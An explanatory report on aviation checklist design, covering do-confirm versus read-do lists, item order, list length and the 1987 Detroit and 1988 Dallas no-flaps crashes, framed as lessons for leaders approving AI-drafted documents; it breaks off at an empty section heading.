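# Checklist design and empty routine: what flight-deck research implies for leaders approving AI drafts

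## What a checklist does and what its designer must choose

A checklist is a written list of things that people must check or do before they move on to the next stage of a job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. civil aviation regulator, defines it in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) as "a tool to reduce the potential for flightcrew error" in configuring an aircraft, which means setting its levers and switches for the next phase of flight. Pilots have used checklists for about a century. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a report for NASA based partly on 72 observed flights, mention U.S. Air Service checklists from 1920 with the line "do not trust any altitude instrument". Ships' crews, nuclear plant operators and surgical teams use checklists too.

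A crew can read every line of a checklist aloud and give the right answers without checking the aircraft. Whether that happens depends partly on the crew and partly on the design of the list.

Shortly before an airliner takes off, its pilots run a before-take-off list. Each line is an item, which names one thing and usually the state that thing should be in. Airlines differ over which items belong on which list, but a simplified version could contain these:

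| Item | Required state | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flaps | 15 degrees | Panels on the rear edge of the wing, which give enough lift at take-off speed |
| Pitot heat | On | Keeps ice out of the tube that measures airspeed |
| Transponder | On | Sends the aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control |

A captain with thousands of hours knows what flaps are for but can still forget to set them when a controller calls at the wrong moment. Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design And Crew Performance* (1995) lists distraction, fatigue, task overload and complacency as the usual reasons crews omit a step. The main job of a checklist is to trap such errors, so that someone notices the forgotten flap lever and moves it.

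Degani and Wiener list eight purposes for a checklist, including dividing the work between the pilots and keeping everyone aware of the state of the aircraft. The last is quality control, which lets managers and regulators supervise how pilots configure the aircraft. A checklist can serve this last purpose without catching errors, because the spoken answers sound the same whether or not anyone has looked.

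### Normal and emergency lists

The before-take-off list is a normal checklist, which crews use on every flight. Non-normal checklists cover emergencies such as an engine failure or smoke in the cockpit. In the Boeing handbook that the surgeon Atul Gawande describes in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), the normal checklists took up three pages and the non-normal ones filled the rest, although most pilots never face most of those situations in their careers.

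Degani and Wiener find that normal and emergency checklists have much the same objectives and differ chiefly in how often crews use them. Pilots rarely need an emergency checklist, and they know that misusing it can turn a malfunction into an accident. They do not always feel that way about a normal checklist, which they may run several times a day. Flight Safety Foundation says complacency is unlikely in an emergency, where urgency and anxiety are the greater threats. Empty routine is therefore mainly a problem with normal checklists.

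### One item in two forms

In a do-confirm checklist, the work comes before the reading. If an aircraft needs a flaps setting of 15 degrees, for example, the first officer moves the lever to 15 during taxi, as part of a memorised sequence of actions that pilots call a flow. Later the captain calls for the checklist, one pilot reads out "Flaps", both look at the lever and the gauge, and the other pilot answers "Fifteen". The pilots would discover during this check if the lever was still at zero.

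In read-do form, pilots follow the checklist like a recipe, doing each step as it is read. The flap lever stays at zero until one pilot reads out "Flaps". The other pilot then moves it to 15 and announces the new setting, and the reader goes on to the next item.

Degani and Wiener call do-confirm "challenge-response" and read-do a "do-list", while the Flight Safety Foundation calls them a "verification list" and a "do list".

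A do-confirm checklist gives the crew two chances to get the flaps right. If the first officer doesn't set them during the flow, the crew can still catch the omission when they run the list. The checklist verifies work that someone has already done, which Degani and Wiener call configuration redundancy. A read-do checklist lacks this redundancy because the crew does each item as they read it. If a radio call interrupts the reader, and they resume one line too low, the flaps stay up and no later item on that list will reveal the omission.

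Invented figures illustrate the benefit. If a first officer forgets the flaps once in 1,000 flights, and a crew running the list overlooks a wrong setting once in 100 times, both failures will coincide once in 100,000 flights. A crew that works by read-do and skips the flaps line once in 1,000 flights will take off without flaps, or come close to it, a hundred times as often.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. A late departure can make pilots rush both the flow and the check. Pilots who have found the flaps down on hundreds of earlier flights also expect to find them down today. Many of the pilots whom Degani and Wiener interviewed said that they had at some time looked at an item in the wrong position, perceived it as right and answered accordingly. Configuration redundancy helps, but less than the arithmetic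 suggests, especially if pilots do not look afresh the second time.

Mutual redundancy means that two pilots check the same item and each other, so that one can catch what the other has missed. It requires two people but no particular order of work. Do-confirm provides it when both pilots look at the flap lever before either accepts the answer. Read-do can provide it too, if the reader watches what the other pilot does. Both methods lose it when the reader looks only at the card. After two-pilot aircraft eliminated the flight engineer, who used to read much of the list, some airlines deliberately gave up this redundancy during certain phases of flight by letting one pilot read and answer the items alone.

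Most airlines use do-confirm for normal checklists, sometimes with read-do for particular stages such as starting the engines. OGHFA's *Normal Checklists and Crew Coordination*, a briefing note from a human-factors guide for aircraft operators, states that normal checklists are not read-and-do lists. For emergency procedures, however, PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023) reports that the FAA tells its inspectors not to approve doing first and verifying afterwards unless the airline has substantial evidence that the method is effective there. This is probably because crews have rarely performed these procedures and so cannot do them from habit.

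### What else the designer decides

A designer should first ask whether the list needs to exist. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Mauro, Barshi and colleagues, 2016) starts with that question for every cockpit procedure and warns that unnecessary procedures encourage pilots to disregard procedures. The next steps are to analyse the task and run repeated trials. The paper reports that, in one evaluated case, new procedures developed this way led to an 84 per cent fall in the errors observers saw airline pilots make. That figure covers a whole redesign, so it doesn't show the separate effect of a list's length or an item's wording.

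A checklist's designer must choose a pause point, a fixed moment when work stops until people have run the list. It must come late enough for the work to be finished and early enough for the team to correct an omission. Columbus Children's Hospital marked its pause point with a small metal tent, stencilled "Cleared for Takeoff", which nurses laid over the scalpel. The surgeon could not begin until a nurse had agreed that the checks were complete and removed the tent.

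The designer must also choose the items and their order. A killer item is one whose omission can by itself cause a disaster. An example from outside aviation is closing the bow doors on the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. In March 1987 the ship left Zeebrugge with the doors open, water flooded the lower car deck, and the ship capsized, killing nearly 200 people. Designers disagree about other items, such as the pilot's shoulder harness, an example Degani and Wiener use. Some designers want it on the list, while others argue that an unfastened harness is very unlikely to lead to an accident and that pilots fasten it by habit anyway.

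That reply contains two tests for a step, how dangerous it is to leave out and how likely a professional is to forget it. In *The Checklist Manifesto*, Daniel Boorman, who designed checklists at Boeing, argues that even critical steps should stay off the list if pilots virtually never miss them. His argument assumes that designers know which steps people miss, but the book concedes that such data are not always available, even in aviation.

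Each added item takes time and attention every time people run the list. Checklist fatigue is the decline in attention and compliance that comes with too many lists, too many items or too much repetition. Degani and Wiener describe the conditions for it without using the term. Pilots on short routes may perform the flight checklists three to ten times a day, and when the list is long, some begin to run only the items they consider critical.

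In a ritual checklist, people give the answers without making the checks. One pilot says "Flaps" and the other says "Fifteen" with eyes on the taxiway ahead, though the lever may be in the wrong position. Almost all the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed agreed that the procedure often became automatic in this way, and some called it "sing-song". Fatigue can lead to ritual, but it can also lead people to skip lines. Skipping is easier to detect because a colleague who knows the list may hear that a line is missing, while a ritual checklist includes every line.

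### From the cockpit to other professions

Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto* did much to spread this vocabulary beyond aviation. He argues that much of the work of software designers, financial managers, police officers and lawyers has become too complex to do reliably from memory. He asked Boorman for advice on design, and Boorman told him to define a clear pause point and to choose between do-confirm and read-do according to the situation. Both terms come from the book's account of that conversation.

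*The Checklist Manifesto* reports that some designers keep a list to five to nine items because they consider that the limit of working memory. Boorman did not insist on the number, since a crew may have twenty seconds in one situation and several minutes in another. But he said that after about sixty to ninety seconds at a pause point, the list often becomes a distraction, and people start "shortcutting" and miss steps. He wanted simple, exact wording in the familiar language of the profession, ideally on a single page, and he insisted that designers test every list in real conditions because first drafts always fail.

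Gawande and Boorman both worked on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. *Perspectives in quality* (Weiser, Haynes and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team borrowed from aviation. It concentrated on killer items, placed three pause points at natural breaks in surgical work, and aimed for a list that a surgical team could complete in 60 to 90 seconds in most situations. Boston University's *Medical Advice from Atul Gawande* describes the resulting checklist as a two-minute inventory of 19 items. That averages about six items per pause, which is within the five-to-nine rule, although the whole list exceeds it.

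Gawande reports that after eight hospitals introduced the checklist, major complications fell by 36 per cent and deaths by 47 per cent. Those results concern one list and the effort that went into introducing it. They do not compare a seven-item list with a fourteen-item one, so they cannot show that the rules of thumb are right.

*RapidRead* (Cirimele, Wu and colleagues, 2014), a study of checklist layouts for medical emergencies, quoted a guideline similar to the book's rule, "fewer than 10 items per pause point", and remarked that such guidelines had not been empirically validated. Its own experiments addressed a different question. In the first, 13 medical professionals looked up answers in five layouts. They needed 5.7 seconds on average with a display that expanded the current step and shrank the others, compared with 9.6 seconds with standard text. Faster lookup is useful to a doctor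 who needs a drug dose in a crisis, but it provides little evidence about whether a team running a familiar list will catch a mistake.

Working memory is also a weaker reason for the five-to-nine rule than it seems. Its limits should matter less with a written list than with a memorised one, because a pilot reading from a card needs to hold only the current item in mind. Boorman's point about time is more persuasive because it rests on what designers have seen crews do, but his figure of sixty to ninety seconds is still an estimate based on experience.

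Other professions also lack some of the conditions that support checklists in a cockpit. Weiser and colleagues point out that a pilot shares the passengers' fate, while in surgery only the patient is at risk. Airline pilots take turns flying and monitoring, so one of them is always responsible for catching errors, whereas most operations have one person with high authority.

An approver, meaning the leader whose signature releases a draft, works even further from these conditions. A department head might receive an eighty-page AI-drafted report an hour before it must go out. She cannot read all of it closely, let alone verify it, and its recipients will rely on her signature as a sign that someone has. She has time for a short checklist, and its designer must decide what she should look at before she signs.

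## Two take-offs without flaps, and when a critical item should be checked

Two American airliners crashed, one in August 1987 and one in August 1988, because their crews tried to take off with the flaps retracted. Both crews had a normal checklist with a line for flaps. The crew at Detroit in 1987 never ran the checklist, while the crew at Dallas in 1988 ran it and the first officer gave the response it called for, although the flaps were still up. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. agency that investigates transport accidents, used the cockpit voice and flight data recorders to reconstruct almost minute by minute how the check failed on each flight.

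### Northwest 255, Detroit, 16 August 1987

Flight 255 was a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 bound for Phoenix with 149 passengers and six crew. Northwest's handbook set out a do-confirm routine. The first officer could extend the flaps once the aircraft had cleared the ramp (the parking area around the gates), and "Flaps" was then the first item on the taxi checklist. The captain had to call for each checklist by name, and if he was slow to do so, the first officer had to ask him about it.

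The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) describes an evening when this routine was disrupted before the aircraft left the gate. The wind was shifting, and at 8.28 p.m. controllers finished changing the direction of take-offs and landings. The crew's take-off calculations were for the old runways. After they had started the engines, a controller told them to expect runway 3 Center, the shortest of the three available. A minute later he cleared them to leave the ramp and gave them a new radio frequency. The first officer repeated the route but did not change the frequency, and then turned to the recorded broadcast of weather and runway information. He would normally have extended the flaps at about this point.

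At 8.37 the captain asked whether they could use the shorter runway. The first officer had to look up the weight limits in a manual and found that they could. During the taxi the captain missed a turn, and a controller had to give the crew a new route and repeat the request to change frequency. At 8.42 the tower sent them onto the runway to wait, and two minutes later it cleared them for take-off.

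In all that time the captain had not called for the taxi checklist, and the first officer had not asked about it. The voice recorder picked up two fragments of it, a remark that the take-off speeds were okay and the captain's mention of the trim setting, but nobody said "Flaps". When the captain began the take-off, the autothrottle would not engage because the crew had also missed the taxi item that prepared it. They corrected that within seconds and carried on. The aircraft left the ground near the end of the runway with its stall warning active, and its left wing hit a light pole half a mile further on. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would have cleared the pole by at least 400 feet if its flaps and slats (the panels on the front edge of the wing) had been set for take-off.

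The aircraft had a warning system that should have sounded when the crew advanced the throttles with the flaps up. It had worked earlier that evening, but at Detroit it was silent because part of the warning unit had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the fault to a circuit breaker but could not determine why it had cut the current. The unit had a failure light, but it was wired to show faults inside the unit and stayed dark when the unit lost power.

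Investigators could not establish why the first officer left the flaps up. They suggested, and Degani and Wiener repeat, that he may have expected the new runway to need a different setting and put the job off until he knew which runway it would be. *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, by Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, opens with this accident and offers a more general explanation. Pilots seldom search their memory for the next step of a routine, because finishing one step prompts the next. The routine is very reliable until something breaks the sequence and removes the prompt. In a random sample of 1,299 incident reports from airline operations, Nowinski and colleagues found 75 that described a memory failure by pilots, and in 74 of these the pilots had forgotten to do something they intended to do. The largest group of failures, with 27 reports, was mainly caused by a missing cue. Thirteen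 crews, for instance, landed without clearance, typically after a controller had told them to contact the tower later instead of at once. The researchers suggest that once a crew has passed the usual point for a task, everything around them is associated in memory with having already done it.

According to that account, leaving the ramp was the first officer's cue to set the flaps, but he was busy with the radio when the aircraft left. By the time he had finished with the weight manual, the aircraft was on the taxiways, where the flaps had already been down on his earlier flights. This is an untestable inference from the timeline, but it fits the fact that nothing else would have reminded him. As Degani and Wiener point out, an aircraft taxis equally well with its flaps up, and pilots usually can't tell by looking out of the cockpit whether the flaps are set.

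"Flaps" was already the first item on the taxi list, so moving it up could not have saved this crew, but a second check might have. Until December 1986, the item was also on the before-take-off list. Crews used to taxi with the flaps at 15 degrees and reset them just before take-off. In 1985 the airline decided that crews should select the take-off setting at the start of the taxi, so they moved the lever only once and had less to do near the runway. It kept "Flaps" on both lists during the changeover and then, with the FAA's approval, deleted it from the before-take-off list. Eight months later, the first officer of Flight 255 ran that list on his own initiative and completed three of its four items properly. If the list had still included flaps, he would probably have read out that item too.

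### Delta 1141, Dallas-Fort Worth, 31 August 1988

The Delta crew's checklist had the flaps item late in the taxi, and the crew reached it. Flight 1141 was a Boeing 727 with 101 passengers and seven crew, including a second officer who read out the checklist. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989), it began taxiing at about 8.37 a.m. and joined a queue. The captain shut down one of the three engines to save fuel. Twenty minutes later, when the aircraft was fourth in line, he ordered the engine restarted.

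Most of Delta's taxi checklist came before the engine restart. The short remainder, which included "Flaps", came after a separate checklist for the delayed engine start. The crew thought they had three aircraft ahead of them. Within 15 seconds of beginning the restart, they heard the controller tell them to move past the others onto the runway. He cleared them for take-off 39 seconds later.

Degani and Wiener quote the investigators' finding that the way the crew ran the checklist changed distinctly at this point. The second officer called "Flaps", and in less than one second the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light". That answer should have meant he had looked at the lever, the gauge and the light for the slats. The flaps were up, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported from the public hearing that investigators later found the lever in the retracted position. The aircraft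 was in the air for about 22 seconds before it struck an antenna beyond the runway. Fourteen people died. As at Detroit, the take-off warning had failed to sound.

The crew shares the blame with the position of the flap check on the list. The NTSB gave inadequate cockpit discipline as part of the probable cause, together with the failed warning. NTSB documents summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) indicated that the pilots had broken federal rules by chatting with a flight attendant for 13 minutes shortly before take-off. Delta had also left much of its cockpit procedure to the captain's discretion, and in interviews after the accident its crews and managers were unclear about whose job it was to verify the flaps. Pilots with those habits might have given the same quick answer at the gate. But the design of the list made matters worse, because the pilots had time to look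 at the lever during their twenty minutes in a queue, and the flap check came only after the queue had vanished.

Forgotten actions that the checklist fails to catch are a recurring cause of accidents. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, examined the 27 major U.S. airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed primarily to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and did not catch the omission with the associated checklist. The count can't show how often checklists fail, because accident records don't include flights on which a crew read "Flaps", saw the lever at zero and moved it.

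On 20 August 2008 an MD-82, the same type as Flight 255, took off from Madrid without its flaps set for take-off. Its take-off warning did not sound either.

### Put the killer items first

Earl Wiener testified at the public hearing on the Detroit crash that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. In the handbooks in his library, he had found little more than advice to make the type visible and the list easy to handle. He and Asaf Degani then wrote a study to try to fill that gap, and much of its advice concerns order and timing.

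Degani and Wiener reason that a captain usually calls for a checklist when the workload is low and an interruption is unlikely, so the crew are most likely to complete the first item. With each further item, it becomes more likely that a controller, mechanic or flight attendant will have interrupted them. Degani and Wiener therefore recommend putting the most critical items as near to the beginning as possible. This can conflict with two of their other recommendations, to follow the layout of the cockpit panels and to keep pace with the people working around the aircraft. In most such cases, they say, the critical item should take precedence.

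Suppose that after each item there is a 2 per cent chance that an interruption ends the list for good. The crew then reach item *n* with probability 0.98 to the power *n* − 1.

| Position of the item | Chance that the crew reach it |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100% |
| 5th | 92% |
| 10th | 83% |
| 20th | 68% |

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the model rests on three assumptions. The first is that the crew start the list, which the Northwest crew did not do. The second is that an interruption is equally likely after every item. On a real taxi, the demands on the crew grow as the aircraft nears the runway, so the last items are probably more likely to be missed than the table suggests. The third is that an interrupted crew never return to the list, which is far too pessimistic. If they resumed at the right item nine times out of ten, they would reach the twentieth item 96 per cent of the time.

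Even 96 per cent would be alarming for an item that can destroy the aircraft if missed, and moving that item to the top has no downside. The crew would still miss as many items, but the missed ones would probably be less critical. A designer who wants crews to miss fewer items has to shorten the list or protect it from interruptions.

Nobody tested the rule in a trial before Degani and Wiener recommended it. They decided against a statistical analysis of the accident databases, chiefly because most reports record the outcome but not the kind of checklist error that contributed to it. Their case rests on interviews, observation, individual incidents and the argument about interruptions. That argument is good, but it supports putting the item early more strongly than putting it in any particular position.

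### Keep the check away from the deadline

Degani and Wiener borrow the idea of tight coupling from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when they have little slack between them, so a delay or mistake in one passes straight to the other. A post office is loosely coupled, because a letter can wait on a shelf and still be delivered. In a chemical plant, one stage often has to follow another immediately.

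A checklist is loosely coupled if people can stop it, correct something and go on. It becomes tightly coupled when it is tied to an event that can't be delayed. Some airlines required crews to complete a take-off checklist on the runway or just before entering it. The crew then had to run it while listening to the tower, watching for aircraft on approach and preparing for take-off. If they found a mistake, they had to correct it in the same few seconds. Delta's flaps check had this weakness, although it was officially a taxi item.

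Managers and captains can also tighten the coupling. On one flight that Degani and Wiener observed, a captain repeatedly delayed starting an engine to save fuel, even when the taxi was short and there was hardly a queue. The economic gain was almost nil, and he ended up starting the engine while steering and watching for landing traffic, and monitored the engine poorly.

Their remedy is to finish the taxi checklist as close to the gate, and as far from the active runway, as possible. This gives the crew time to put things right and leaves them free to look outside when they need to. One captain reported that he and his co-pilot were both busy with the checklist when he mistook the active runway for a taxiway. He braked just short of it, and another aircraft passed on its take-off run.

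A designer can sometimes loosen the coupling just by changing when a checklist counts as complete. At one airline, the crew could not call the landing checklist complete until the flaps were fully down, and sometimes that happened only 500 feet above the height at which they had to decide whether to land. Another airline let crews finish the list once the first stage of the flaps was out. That was a reasonable risk, since extending the flaps is part of slowing down to land and the pilots can feel the effect. Degani and Wiener searched incident reports from 1983 to 1989 and found no crew that had landed without flaps, but many that had missed other duties while running the landing checklist.

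### Start a short list again after an interruption

Crews cannot avoid every interruption, so they need a way to get back to the right line. A paper list doesn't show which lines they have already done. In 1983 a Republic Airlines DC-9-82 was climbing when a knob came off the autopilot and distracted both pilots. The captain called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer began it, planning to pause partway until the captain wanted the flaps retracted. After the order to retract them and a call to change radio frequency, he went back to the list. He later wrote that he might have left the centre-tank fuel pumps off. At 35,000 feet the wing tanks ran dry and both engines stopped, although the centre tank still held all the fuel the flight needed. The crew turned on every pump as part of the emergency checklist, and the engines restarted at 12,200 feet.

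Some airlines told pilots to say "hold" and name the item whenever they stopped partway through a checklist. Most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely did so. Many instead kept a thumb on the current line, which works until they need that hand for something else or the list runs to a second column. One U.S. airline required crews to go back to the top of the list, which Degani and Wiener thought reasonable only for fairly short lists.

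At the same invented rate of 2 per cent, a crew running a twenty-item list would be interrupted, and have to start again, on about one run in three. With five items, it would happen on about one run in thirteen. People will soon ignore a rule that sends them back to the top of a long list every third time.

Barshi (2021), a NASA research psychologist, writes in the column *Insight* that pilots still resist starting again because they don't always have the time and because they feel sure they remember where they stopped. That certainty is unreliable in pilots who fly several legs a day, because they can mistake a memory of setting a switch on the previous leg for a memory of setting it on this one. Barshi wrote the column because recent incident reports showed an increase in checklist errors, including cases where crews discovered that the flaps were wrong only after they had rolled onto the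 runway.

Restarting a checklist doesn't help a crew who never began it, as at Detroit. Something other than the captain's memory has to start the list. Barshi describes one solution, which Boeing adopted on the 787, where the before-take-off checklist appears on the screen automatically when the aircraft nears the departure end of the runway.

### Late changes, and what to repeat

There is a serious argument for checking critical items late. In 1969, after a Pan American Boeing 707 took off without flaps and crashed, the NTSB recommended that checklists remind crews "immediately prior to takeoff" that they had completed every critical item. An early check can confirm only what was true at the time. A crew's assigned runway can change, as it did at Detroit, and the new runway can require a different flap setting. Barshi notes that crews sometimes have the flaps set correctly for a take-off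 other than the one they are about to make.

A check can also come so early that nobody can complete it. One crew at Denver reached the fuel item on their preflight list before the fuel truck had arrived. They postponed the item, finished the list and took off. About ten minutes into the flight, the second officer noticed that nobody had refuelled the aircraft, and they turned back. The incident report, quoted by Degani and Wiener, estimated that in about three-quarters of the airline's Denver departures the fuel was not yet on board at that stage. Most of its crews there therefore had to postpone the item and remember to return to it.

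Some actions have to come late in a checklist, even if its designer would prefer them earlier. On an Air New Orleans commuter aircraft that crashed in 1987, the crew had to advance two engine-speed levers just before take-off, as the last item on the before-take-off list. Both pilots were new to the aircraft and used to a type on which they set the levers before taxiing. The NTSB concluded that, with a controller adding to the urgency, they may have fallen back on the old habit and begun the take-off believing that the levers were already set.

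These cases show that checking late has real drawbacks, but they don't justify relying on an early check alone. Degani and Wiener propose checking a very few items both early and late. The crew set and check the flaps and trim during the taxi, while there is time to correct them, and check them again before take-off in case the runway or the weight has changed. If an interruption makes them miss one check, they still have the other. Northwest's crews checked twice for a year and a half, as a by-product of the changeover, until the airline tidied the list.

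Degani and Wiener would repeat only one or two checklist items, chosen because an error could be fatal and because the correct setting may change after the first check. Flaps meet both conditions, while the shoulder harness meets neither. Repeating many more items is tempting after an accident, but they warned that too much emphasis could weaken a crew's performance on the whole list. They also found that duplication was common at airlines with long, detailed checklists.

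## NASA's study of 72 flights and the length of a checklist

Every repeated item lengthens a checklist, and airlines in the 1980s already disagreed widely about how long one should be. Degani and Wiener recorded that disagreement in their 1990 report for NASA, along with what pilots did when a list was longer or shorter than they liked.

The report grew out of Degani's master's thesis, which Wiener directed. They began by studying the readability of the printed card, but came to see this as only the surface of the problem. They decided that the ideas behind checklists and the social reasons some pilots misused or ignored them mattered more.

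For the field study, the researchers watched 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours of flying, from the observer's seat of Boeing 737s and 757s at one U.S. airline. They didn't tell the crews what they were looking for. They also interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven major U.S. airlines, and searched three databases of accidents and incidents. One, run by NASA, holds voluntary reports in which pilots describe their own mistakes.

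*Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993), published in the journal *Human Factors*, is a shorter version of the report. In it, Degani and Wiener state that they did not intend the study to provide statistical estimates, and that the observers took no notes and filled in no forms during the flights.

The study is therefore good evidence that certain habits exist, but it tells us little about how common they are. If the observers saw several pilots answer before looking, pilots do this on ordinary flights, even with a stranger sitting behind them. But "several" could mean three crews or fifteen, and "almost all the pilots interviewed" means almost all of fifteen people. The incident reports come only from pilots who noticed an error and chose to write about it. Most importantly for the question of length, nobody compared how many items similar crews missed with a long checklist and a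 short one.

Turner and Huntley's 1991 report for the FAA, *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals*, had the same limitation. They reviewed documents from 15 carriers, incident reports and a survey of airline pilots, and also watched crews at work. Those methods can reveal obstacles to using a checklist, but they can't isolate the effect of its length.

### From 13 items to 81

One airline's checklist for the DC-9-50, a short- to medium-range jet, had 81 items for engine start, taxi and take-off. Its pilots told Degani and Wiener they were worried about poor checklist discipline on short routes. Some older aircraft had as many as 76 items on the before-engine-start list alone for the first flight of the day, and 37 at intermediate stops.

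Two airlines flying the Boeing 757 differed almost as much. Between engine start and take-off, one required its pilots to check 50 items and the other 13. Degani and Wiener had excluded items that were unique to one airline, so different equipment doesn't explain the gap.

This is partly because the 757 monitors many of its own systems and alerts the crew when certain steps are undone. Boeing left those steps off its normal checklist and included other steps only if omitting them would directly harm normal operation. The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, recommended the same policy. Some airlines made their crews check the monitored items anyway, because computers can fail. They could point to Detroit and Dallas, where the take-off warnings had not sounded.

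Crews with the 13-item list left some of the checking to a machine, so comparing it with the 50-item list is not straightforward. An organisation that cuts its list to 13 items without such a machine loses those checks.

### Listing everything, or only what matters

The argument for a long list is that the checklist verifies that the aircraft is ready, so a pilot who forgets a setting during the flow has a second chance to catch it only if it is on the list. U.S. regulations also supported a long list by requiring a procedure that included each item necessary for safety and did not make pilots rely on memory for what to check.

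An incident at Chicago shows the danger of leaving items off a checklist. Mechanics worked on an airliner until 15 minutes before departure and left its start levers, which control the fuel to the engines, in the idle position instead of cut-off. The airline's full checklist, used for the first flight of the day, included those levers, but the shorter one for intermediate stops did not, and all three crew members missed them. During the start, one pilot looked down and saw that an engine was already accelerating. Its temperature peaked at or just below the permitted maximum.

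Crews use the checklist as a backup after they have already done the work once, so if it takes too long they may rush it or leave it in its slot. A long list can also interfere with flying. Degani and Wiener cite a 1979 NASA study of 169 airline reports about distraction. In 22 of them the distraction was the checklist, and in all 22 the crew had put it ahead of the demands of air traffic control. Degani and Wiener believe that a shorter list would interfere with other tasks less often.

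These arguments are partly about different errors, which an invented example can separate. Suppose an aircraft has 50 settings, 13 of them critical, and the flow leaves each one wrong on one flight in 1,000. A crew with only the 13 critical items overlooks a wrong setting once in 100 times. A crew with all 50 items hurries and overlooks five in 100. Over 10,000 flights, these errors would remain:

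| Checklist | Uncorrected errors in the 13 critical settings | Uncorrected errors in the other 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 items | 1.3 | 370 |
| 50 items | 6.5 | 18.5 |

The long list leaves far fewer errors in total but five times as many dangerous ones. That result depends entirely on the assumption that crews check each item less carefully when the list is longer. If they checked all 50 items as carefully as they would check 13, the long list would leave the same number of errors in the critical settings as the short one and far fewer in the others.

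Crews probably pay less attention to each item on a longer checklist. Degani and Wiener cite laboratory research showing that people make more errors when they respond faster. If a crew can spare three minutes for its checklists before take-off, it has about two seconds per item for 81 items and almost 14 seconds per item for 13. But nobody had measured how much worse the checking becomes on the longer list, and the choice between the lists depends on that.

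The right length for a checklist also depends on how often people use it. Pilots on long routes run the flight checklists once or twice a day and may spend hours over water with few places to land. The long-haul pilots interviewed objected less to long, detailed lists, which might be their last chance to fix a problem.

### What crews do with a long list

Some of the observed pilots sped up the do-confirm routine by grouping items. The reader called several together, and the other pilot answered them in a row. With the simplified list from the start of this report, the reader would call "Flaps, pitot heat, transponder" and the other pilot would reply "Fifteen, on, on". The crew must then remember which items they have covered and in what order, which a written list is meant to spare them. It is also harder for the reader to watch three controls than one.

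Crews with long checklists also tended to do items while reading them. They skipped switches such as those for the lights, pitot heat and transponder during the flow, then set each one when they reached it on the list. This saves a step, but it turns a do-confirm list into a read-do list and removes the redundancy of setting the configuration and then checking it. Degani and Wiener saw crews do this only with non-critical items. They warned that the habit could easily spread to critical ones, which is plausible, but they did not report seeing that happen.

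Several pilots seem to have sensed that their official check was weak. Some answered every item promptly and only afterwards looked over the controls to see whether their answers were true. Others ran a private check from memory just before take-off. These habits can catch an error, but they need spare time after the checklist, which any interruption can take away.

Pope (1991), in *Checklists*, describes business pilots who ran the complete list on the first flight of the day and let the captain call for a "shortened checklist" on later legs. An agreed short version is better than a private one because both pilots know which items it contains, but it still relies on someone having judged correctly what can change between flights. At Chicago, the airline's own shortened list failed because mechanics had moved a control that the crew did not expect anyone to touch.

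### How a list becomes a dumping site

Managers and regulators often add items to a checklist in response to a particular mistake. Degani and Wiener describe how the checklist becomes a "dumping site" that they use to settle discipline problems or show that they have dealt with something.

Twice, 757s at one airline landed with flight attendants standing in the aisle. Lowering the landing gear automatically turned on the no-smoking sign, which was supposed to tell the attendants to prepare the cabin. After the incidents, the FAA's inspector for the airline required pilots to operate the sign by hand and added this to the before-landing checklist. The danger to the attendants was real, but the remedy gave pilots another task on every landing, during a busy part of the flight when the automatic sign had been designed to reduce their work.

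Lists also grow when an airline wants its checklists to match across fleets. It may add an item that matters on one type of aircraft to the list for another type where it means little. According to Degani and Wiener, legal departments will always want to include a doubtful item. Managers may want a long list because they can't watch crews set up the aircraft, and a line for every setting gives them some assurance that crews have set it.

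Removing an item is much harder than adding one. An added item shows that someone has acted, but nobody can see the benefit of removing one, which is a little more attention for the items that remain. Degani and Wiener point out that a minimal list's success is hard to measure in daily operation and even harder to defend after an accident. Northwest's removal of the second flaps check, eight months before the Detroit crash, is an uncomfortable example.

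But leaving every item in place also has a drawback. Each item added to satisfy an official can make pilots take the whole procedure less seriously, and that loss of motivation can build up over time. The first guideline in the 1990 report is that airlines should avoid using the checklist to resolve discipline problems. The journal version has eleven guidelines instead of sixteen and omits this one.

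The same complaint arises outside aviation. *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, a study of restaurant and food inspection, cites a veteran food safety auditor who claimed that about 70 per cent of checklist items were irrelevant to food safety. One auditor's estimate is weak evidence for the percentage, but it suggests that inspectors also see checklists fill up with items that serve other purposes.

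### Two crews who skipped a short list

The same field study complicates the case for short lists. Degani watched six crews fly the 757, and on one leg two of them did not perform the flight-phase checklists. The card stayed in its slot from partway through the taxi until landing, and an approach chart covered the other copy on the control yoke. The first officers did not comment.

Degani and Wiener thought the pilots had been tempted to memorize the list because it had so few items. A pilot who believes he knows the whole list has less reason to reach for the card, and if he then forgets an item, nothing prompts him. A very short list would therefore be vulnerable to missed items because it is easy to learn.

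The evidence for that explanation is weak. Four of the six crews had the same short list and used it, and even if the six had been a random sample, two out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 78 per cent. In both of the other cases, the captain was the pilot not flying, and the leg was a very short one that followed a long one and ended the day's work. Fatigue, or a first officer's reluctance to correct a captain, could explain the silence just as well as the length of the list.

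Degani and Wiener also saw memorising on the Boeing 727, where a flight engineer ran every checklist on a trip from memory, with the card wedged into a crack at the edge of his panel. Some pilots on night flights took out the card but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card and recited the list without removing it from its slot. People can memorise a longer list through repetition too, so lengthening the list would not be a reliable fix. The 757 observation shows that cutting a list to its critical items won't make people read it.

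### Counting omissions, with and without tick marks

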